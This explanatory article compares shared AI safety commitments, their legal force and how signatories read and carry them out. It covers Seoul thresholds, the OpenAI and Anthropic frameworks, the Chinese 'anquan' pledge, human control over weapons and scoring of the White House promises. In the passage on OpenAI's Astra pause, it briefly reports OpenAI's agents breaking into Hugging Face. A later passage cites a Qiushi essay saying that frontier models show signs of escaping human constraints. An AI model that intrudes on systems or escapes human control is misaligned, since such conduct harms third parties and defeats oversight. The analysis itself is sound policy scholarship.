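# Managing divergent interpretations of shared AI safety principles and commitments

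## The main shared AI safety commitments and their legal force

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have joined several shared texts on AI safety, most voluntary and one a treaty. Signatories have not always interpreted the same text in the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". Anthropic has a policy that describes levels of capability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. IBM made the same promise and published a summary of its existing governance practices. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not count that summary as a framework for severe risks. IBM may well think the summary is enough, and the Seoul text does not give anyone the authority to decide.

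A signatory is a government or company that has formally joined a shared text. A commitment is a promise stated in such a text, whether or not it is legally binding. Two signatories have a difference in reading when they accept the same words but disagree about what the words require.

### Frontier safety frameworks and risk thresholds

At Seoul, each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. In outline, a company picks the harms it is worried about, such as help with making a biological weapon. For each harm it sets a risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the framework requires a stated response. It tests its models before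 release, and where appropriate during training, and compares the results with the threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs more safeguards. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to check whether a model has crossed them. Most companies have used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model that could talk a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen would cross a capability threshold however well the company guards it. The same model might stay below a threshold for the risk that remains after safeguards, because filters and access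 controls reduce that risk.

The text is also somewhat vague about whose judgement matters. Thresholds mark the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and the implication is that the company decides this. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters contributes only "as appropriate".

### Treaties, domestic law and non-binding instruments

Only one of the main AI safety texts is a treaty, the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, though some treaties also admit bodies such as the EU. A state usually joins by signing the treaty, which signals support, and later ratifying it, which is its formal consent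 to be bound.

No company can be party to the Council of Europe's AI convention. Article 30 opens it to members of the Council of Europe, the other states that helped draft it and the EU, and Article 31 lets the organisation invite further states later. Obligations under any treaty between states are owed by one state to another, and a company has no capacity in international law to take them on. OpenAI is subject to the law of the places where it does business, so a treaty can change what OpenAI does only if a state that has ratified the treaty passes or applies a law of its own.

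That law is domestic law, which a country's legislature enacts and its regulators and courts enforce. EU regulations have much the same effect on a company that sells in Europe, because they bind it directly.

A non-binding instrument states expectations without creating legal obligations. The verbs in a text are a poor guide to whether it is binding. Signatories to the Paris declaration of November 2026 repeatedly "commit", but the declaration has no ratification clause and no penalty. The version on the Government of the Netherlands' website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is labelled a "diplomatic statement".

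Voluntary commitments let companies try out different ways of meeting a promise and follow one approach across countries whose legal systems differ, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But the paper adds that, with no penalty for non-compliance, a company can stay out, join and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can check.

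### The six texts

| Text | Date | Who has joined | Legal force | Who may interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 16 companies, the last in July 2024 | Non-binding | Nobody named |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Issued by the G7 governments for AI developers | Non-binding | Nobody named |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 20 companies, four of them since February 2025 | Non-binding | Nobody named |
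| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not yet in force | Conference of the Parties, by recommendation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Voluntary, but tied to binding EU law | EU AI Office, by guidance |
| Paris declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 or 10 companies, as of 10 November 2026 | Non-binding | Nobody named |

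The White House commitments came first. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple the following summer. They made eight promises on matters such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security and public reporting. The promises were to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Much of the wording is loose, with no test of whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. The White House also set up no way to monitor the promises. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the companies' commitments were not undone.

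The G7 code, a product of the Hiroshima process, differs from the others because governments wrote it as guidance for companies. The Seoul commitments returned to the White House model of named companies making promises, with the British and South Korean governments as hosts. In February 2025 Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen (MLex, 2025), which increased the number of Chinese companies on the list.

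The Council of Europe convention would be the strongest of the six on paper, but it does not bind anyone yet. It can enter into force no sooner than three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures, one ratification (the EU's, on 15 May 2026) and no date of entry into force. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gave the same number of signatures in September and called the EU the convention's first Party. Even if four more signatories had ratified that month, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

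The convention also has large gaps, at least for frontier models. It doesn't cover national defence, or research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what a frontier safety framework covers happens at that stage. The Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, may make recommendations on interpretation. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, as the convention has no court of its own.

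Parties can adopt different policies under Article 3 of the convention without disagreeing about what the article means, though the difference is easy to mistake for disagreement. The article requires each party to address the risks that private companies create, and to declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will take the first option, and Ukraine the second.

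The EU declared under the same article that it will apply the principles through the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Treaty commitments usually reach companies through legislation like this, and the EU code of practice is a late step in that process. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that companies may use it to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Signing gives a company an easier way to prove that it meets Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which set duties for providers of general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show by other means that it meets them, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that it may face more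 requests for information and for access to its models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

The code is thus voluntary in a narrower sense than the Seoul commitments. A company can decline to sign the code, but the Act still binds it if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The AI Office, part of the Commission, may issue guidance to clarify the code's concepts, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the code's application coherent.

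The Paris declaration is the newest of the six, and both governments and companies signed it. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share information about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

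The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and includes no civil society bodies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments but does not explain the omission of Sakana AI. Any count of signatories therefore needs a date and a source.

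The official texts also differ by one word. In the Dutch version, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The English text in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) matches it, but Canada's version lacks "verification". The difference may matter little, because the word appears in a passage about areas of consensus and not in one of the commitments. Still, signatories could easily disagree about verification, and a Canadian official and a Dutch one could do so while each correctly quoted their own government's page.

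Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all four sets of commitments that were open to companies (White House, Seoul, EU and Paris). Google signed all but Paris, and Meta signed only the White House and Seoul commitments. For the four companies that signed everything, a single practice such as outside testing may have to satisfy several differently worded promises. Only the EU code has an office that can clarify its wording.

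### Differences in reading and what gets mistaken for them

People often blame a dispute on differing interpretations when it has another cause. This sometimes suits them, since a company that has broken a promise looks better if it can claim to have understood the promise differently.

Samsung is plausibly a case of real disagreement over what the Seoul commitments mean. It signed them and has published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", which METR lists separately from the frameworks of other signatories. Two people could agree on every fact about this document and still disagree about whether a policy for AI that runs on people's own devices is a framework "focused on severe risks", because they interpret that phrase differently.

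The Seoul companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and any company that had published nothing by then had failed to comply under any interpretation. METR lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the deadline. The list is undated, and some of the six may have published a framework since.

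Sometimes the commitment itself changes. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. By September, as Wang and colleagues record, they applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had itself produced. Only the September wording would cover a new model that is its company's best so far but weaker than GPT-4. Two people reading different versions would therefore disagree about that company's duties, even if each read their text correctly. They would need to establish which version the company had agreed to before arguing over its meaning.

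The last possibility is a disagreement about facts. The White House signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), including with programmes to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues searched for public evidence of this and gave 11 of the 16 companies a score of zero. They accept that a company might have good protections but not disclose them, for security or other reasons. If one of the 11 companies objected to its score, both sides might agree on what an insider threat programme is and disagree only about whether the company has one. Someone would have to check the company's protections to settle this, because clearer wording would not help.

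## How to locate a difference in reading

Two signatories who disagree about a promise can both quote it accurately, so comparing quotations rarely gets anyone far. The disagreement becomes visible only when the words have to settle a particular case. A reader can look for such a case in four steps:

1. Isolate the clause. Copy out the one promise at issue, with any definitions that apply to it.
2. Mark every term that has no definition and every qualifier, such as "adequately" or "as appropriate".
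3. Write out each signatory's reading as a rule that someone else could apply, using the signatory's own documents where they exist.
4. Find a concrete case, real or invented, on which the rules give different answers.

If no case turns up that the signatories would judge differently, they probably differ only in wording. If one does, stipulating its facts in advance ("suppose the model can do this") prevents anyone from avoiding the question by disputing what the model does. The same steps work when drafters have left a term vague on purpose.

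### The Seoul clause on intolerable risk

Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments (AGORA's copy), each company will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe", "adequately", "intolerable" or the "trusted actors" who should help define the thresholds.

The verbs matter too. In the commitments, companies "will" set thresholds, but those thresholds "should" reflect outside input, align with international agreements that the home government has joined, and come with specific examples of intolerable situations. The UK government was firmer about outside input in its press release, writing that companies "will take input from trusted actors". A company that consulted nobody has therefore broken a promise under the press release's wording, but only ignored a recommendation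 under that of the commitments.

Governments have not set shared thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the Paris declaration of November 2026 contained none. Each company's own framework is therefore the best evidence of how that company reads the clause.

**Who decides.** Senior executives at Anthropic and OpenAI decide how their companies' safety policies are applied. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company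 leaders reviews the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends what to do about a model, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI takes feedback from the US government "where appropriate".

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what counts as severe harm. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down card payments across a continent for a month and costs $300 billion, but nobody dies and the system recovers. OpenAI's definition clearly covers the attack, while Anthropic's arguably does not.

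A single company can define the same term in more than one way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU AI Act, warns that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone describing OpenAI's reading has to say which document it comes from.

**What the baseline is.** Whether a model gives someone dangerous help depends on what that person could have done without it. Imagine a model that teaches a biology graduate far more about growing a known pathogen than a library and a 2021 search engine could, but no more than a free model that anyone can already download. METR's comparison of company frameworks, together with the two policies above, gives these answers:

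| Framework | Whom the model would help | Compared with | Does the invented model cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Yes, if the added harm is severe |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | What the model would "uniquely enable" | Probably not |
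| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Unclear |

OpenAI and Meta reach opposite answers here. The free model does not affect OpenAI's answer, because it did not exist in 2021, but it decides Meta's on the natural reading of "uniquely". Microsoft would rate a model low risk if it only repeated public information, but it is unclear whether the output of someone else's free model counts as public information.

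Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline, but for a separate threshold about well-funded teams designing novel weapons. Comparing that baseline with OpenAI's 2021 baseline would be a mistake because they concern different questions.

The companies also seem to set their thresholds at different levels of risk. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its critical capability levels as points where a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". A heightened risk can still be tolerable, so Google may have set its thresholds below the point where risk becomes intolerable, which the Seoul wording allows. Crossing a threshold at Google therefore may not mean the same thing as crossing one at Meta.

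### A case with numbers

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are easier to compare, because both Anthropic and OpenAI give figures. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, and automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross the threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

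Suppose that AI triples the pace of progress at a company for half a year, that 2024 is a fair baseline for both tests, and that the model is not a superhuman researcher. The speedup would cross Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold threshold for "Critical". The model would probably still reach OpenAI's lower "High" level, which is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but in this category "High" requires only tighter security.

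Readers of Anthropic's policy have already done much the same exercise. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the February version referred to AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These can differ, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

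In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

In July Anthropic settled a further case, in which overall progress is steady but would have slowed badly without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and a steady trend is no sign of that. Nobody could have inferred this answer from the February wording, and someone had to think of the case before it could be settled.

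### What crossing a threshold triggers

At the Critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

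Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the threshold does not fully explain the slowdown.

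The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI halted further development depends partly on how one reads the rule. It could mean stopping all work on the model until the new standard exists. OpenAI appears to have read it as stopping only the work that does not meet stricter controls. The start date is also uncertain. A strict reader might apply the rule from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the level out, and a lenient one from 1 September, when it made the formal finding. On the lenient reading, the duty to halt may never have applied, because by then OpenAI considered the safeguards ready. To decide between a breach and a permitted partial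 pause, an outsider would need settled wording and the date when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking skills would not cross any of them on those skills alone, though Anthropic might restrict it under other policies. The Seoul text doesn't list severe risks, so both companies can claim to have followed it.

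The sharpest disagreement is about what a signatory must do when a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. If the signatory cannot keep its own model's risk below the threshold, paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, read literally, requires it to stop, because signatories promise not to "develop or deploy" such a model.

OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards in that situation, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has split its policy into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing.

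The literal reading of the Seoul text seems stronger to me than the companies' reading, if only because an exception as large as theirs would normally appear in the text. Paragraph IV is about risks from the company's own model measured against "pre-defined thresholds", and it has no exception for what competitors do. The companies' reading has some support, since the text tells them to consider the context in which they deploy a model, and that context includes a world that already contains the unguarded model.

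Even the "or" in "develop or deploy" has led companies to write different frameworks. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development.

### Anquan and the Chinese commitments

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhipu had already signed the Seoul text. The Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). An English speaker has to choose one word or use both, as the English version of the pledge did.

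The case for convergence comes from *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Singer compared the two sets of commitments and found close similarities, including some identical language. In both, companies promise to red-team models for severe threats, be open about what models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for managing risk. Singer took this as good reason to think the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. The state connection added weight, because the think tank that announced the Chinese pledge is under China's industry ministry.

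Singer also found that the Chinese commitments go further on the security of data and critical infrastructure and include a line on open-source models, while the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches them. Singer suggested that Beijing might find red lines too restrictive because it is keen to use AI for economic growth. This difference is in the texts themselves, since a general promise about security does not set a threshold for halting development, however one interprets *anquan*.

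The objection comes from Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. Colville looked at standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. The standards also require red-teaming. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standards helped write, treats Taiwan's democratisation as one such violation.

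Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave stock replies about government support for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored ones.

A good test case is a model that has passed every test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that gives a full and accurate account of how Taiwan became a democracy. It is *anquan* if the pledge means roughly what Seoul means, but not if the regulator's standards show what the pledge means.

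I don't think either side has shown which answer the signatories would give. Singer's evidence is that the words match, but we would expect that whether or not the companies read them alike. Colville's evidence shows what a company must do to launch a chatbot legally in China, whatever it thinks its pledge means, and asking three chatbots one question is a small test. A red-teaming report that a signatory had written under the pledge would be better evidence than either.

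Official Chinese statements from November 2026 support Singer somewhat. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, the state planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It is now hard to argue that Chinese officials leave catastrophic risk out of *anquan*. But Colville's point still holds, because the word can cover both catastrophic risk and political control, and a company could keep a promise about one while neglecting the other.

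### When a treaty exists in several languages

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out a rule for this problem. If the parties have authenticated a treaty in more than one language, each version has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. Unauthenticated translations do not have that status. Readers are to presume that the terms mean the same thing in every authentic version. If a comparison still shows a difference, they first apply the ordinary methods of interpretation, such as looking at the term's context and purpose. If that fails, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, given the treaty's object and purpose.

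The LaGrand case shows how to locate a difference in reading. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to help from the German consulate. It executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the International Court of Justice, which on 3 March ordered that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to prevent Walter's execution until the Court had decided the case. Arizona executed Walter the same day.

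Whether the United States had broken a legal obligation depended on Article 41 of the Court's Statute, and the English and French versions of that article differ. In English, the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. In French, the measures *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The execution was the concrete case in which the two wordings led to different answers.

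In 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding. It found that the two versions did not fully agree and applied the rule in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention for reconciling them. The Court treated that rule as customary law, so it applied to the United States, which has never ratified the Convention. The Statute is meant to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions. If a state could ignore an interim order, it might destroy the rights at stake before the Court could rule on them.

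Article 33 would apply directly to the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose English and French texts are equally authentic. It doesn't apply to the Seoul commitments or the Chinese pledge, because they are not treaties, but readers can still usefully follow the same order of work. They can find out which versions the signatories approved, look for a meaning that fits all of them, and only then argue from purpose. The last step would be difficult with *anquan*, because the purpose of the Chinese pledge is also in dispute.

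### Human control over weapons

In February 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that the meaning of "human control" isn't obvious, though companies and governments also use that phrase as if it were.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Amodei accepted partially autonomous weapons and agreed that fully autonomous ones might one day be needed, but said current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

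OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published part of the wording. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but ruled out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract tied this limit to the rules in force at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves.

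All three could say that they kept humans in control. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, is needed to see how they differ. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander might choose an area and a two-hour window for a drone that has passed the Pentagon's review. An AI model would then pick targets within those limits and attack without anyone's approval.

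Anthropic's limit rules out the strike, at least if choosing the area doesn't count as being in the loop. The Pentagon's position allows it if the operation is lawful and the commander's judgement was "appropriate". OpenAI's wording forbids the strike only if an existing rule requires human control in those circumstances. Even without such a rule, the cloud-only arrangement might make the strike impractical. On this case, OpenAI's limit is closer to the Pentagon's position than to Anthropic's, although the two companies' limits look much alike in a press summary.

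### Measuring disagreement

A single case can show that a difference exists. To find out how large it is, give two assessors the same set of cases and see how often they agree. Some of that agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

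The following illustration is invented. Two assessors read 50 short descriptions of models and decide whether each model has crossed an "intolerable" risk threshold.

| | Second assessor: crossed | Second assessor: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: crossed | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First assessor: not crossed | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The assessors agree on 20 + 15 = 35 cases, or 70 per cent. If each had made the same number of "crossed" and "not crossed" judgements at random, they would have agreed on about 15 "crossed" cases (25 × 30 / 50) and 10 "not crossed" ones (25 × 20 / 50), or 50 per cent of the total. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This puts their agreement 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect, a much weaker result than the raw 70 per cent suggests.

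Correcting for chance agreement matters most when crossings are rare. Suppose the first assessor finds only 10 crossings and the second only 9, and they again agree on 35 of the 50 cases. They both answer "not crossed" in 33 of those cases, and agree on only two of the 17 models that either of them flagged. Because both answer "not crossed" most of the time, chance alone would give 34.6 agreements, so kappa falls to about 0.03.

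If both assessors apply the same framework, a low agreement score (kappa) suggests that the framework is unclear or that one of them has misunderstood it. If one applies OpenAI's framework and the other Meta's, a low score may reflect a real difference between the companies. Scores from different sets of cases are not comparable, because choosing harder cases can lower kappa.

The cases on which the assessors disagreed are usually more useful than the score. The first table has fifteen, and in ten of them only the second assessor saw a crossing, so that assessor is probably using a lower threshold. The next step is to ask both assessors to explain those ten. If they point to different facts, the descriptions need more detail. If they accept the same facts but point to different words in the clause, those are the words to mark.

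## How signatories have carried out the same commitments

The most detailed record covers the White House commitments, which sixteen companies signed in almost the same form. Wang and colleagues scored every company on 30 indicators. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments, but still had to decide what would count as meeting it. For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

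The team counted only what a company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Where a promise concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A score of zero meant that they had not found enough evidence. The company might have done nothing, done the work without disclosing it, or done something that it thought was enough but the scorers did not.

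Even the scorers read the commitments differently. Two of them scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, before the whole team settled the rest. About 53 per cent of the final judgements were passes. If both scorers passed companies at roughly that rate, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.51. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. The scorers at least had a shared rubric and could talk to each other, whereas the White House gave the companies no rubric.

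### The White House scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. The average score was 53.3 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the first six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the rest. Membership directly helped with at least one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but one indicator is worth only about three percentage points.

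| Promise | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

The weakest result was on model weights, where the average score is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference is due to Palantir. The introduction lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it all three points.

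Either figure mostly reflects missing disclosure, since the commitments did not require companies to describe how they protect their weights. But at least one company met each of the three indicators based on public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

Public reporting is different because the companies promised to disclose information, and the commitments say their reports should include safety evaluations. Only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting these evaluations. A company that ran good evaluations but published none has not kept that promise, at least for a model within the commitments' scope.

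Watermarking received the highest score in the study, but that score is also the least informative. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, eight of them because they made no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight companies averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still the best result in the study, though one of them, Apple, scored zero.

Wang and colleagues trace this to a decision to give essentially the same text to companies with very different businesses. Some signatories build frontier models, while others mostly do not develop models. A promise to protect unreleased weights makes little sense for the latter, yet they could score zero on it and look negligent. On watermarking, the same mismatch gave companies full marks. A company's overall percentage therefore reflects its business model as well as its conduct, so the gap between OpenAI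 and a company near the bottom does not cleanly measure how seriously each took its commitments.

### Companies' own claims to have complied

Eight of the sixteen companies had published or discussed their own accounts of how they met the commitments. Wang and colleagues used these accounts as evidence but still applied their own test for each indicator, and they sometimes rejected a company's conclusion about its own compliance.

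Meta said it had met the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted that material as public reporting instead, because they took sharing to mean giving other companies or governments something beyond what was already public. Their reading is the more natural one, since public reporting was already a separate promise. But this looks like a real difference in interpretation, because the commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and a document that anyone can download reaches both. The disagreement had little effect on Meta's score, since the company earned three of the four points for information sharing on other evidence.

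Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Even if both sides agreed on what the promise meant, it could remain unclear whether Salesforce had kept it. Salesforce could have settled this by stating the programme's scope.

The scorers were also strict about sharing with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Selling AI to government agencies or testifying to Congress did not count. But the companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing, and a company in early talks with an agency could reasonably say it was doing that.

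Wang and colleagues scored vaguer promises generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scorers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the commitments provided no way to weigh one against the other. A stricter team could have produced a noticeably different ranking from the same documents.

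They praise Anthropic's web page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken under each, including commitments that appear in similar form in several texts. The page does not prove that Anthropic has complied, and Anthropic got no points for the promise on society's greatest challenges. But the page shows outsiders what Anthropic thinks each promise requires, which is hard to find out for most signatories.

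### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was still a draft, and OpenAI's was marked "Beta".

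Some of the twelve would have had a framework anyway. Anthropic's dates from September 2023 and OpenAI's from December 2023, months before Seoul. The deadline probably mattered more for Meta and Microsoft. According to Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which holds a copy of METR's list, Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft followed on 8 February, and the summit was under way by 10 February.

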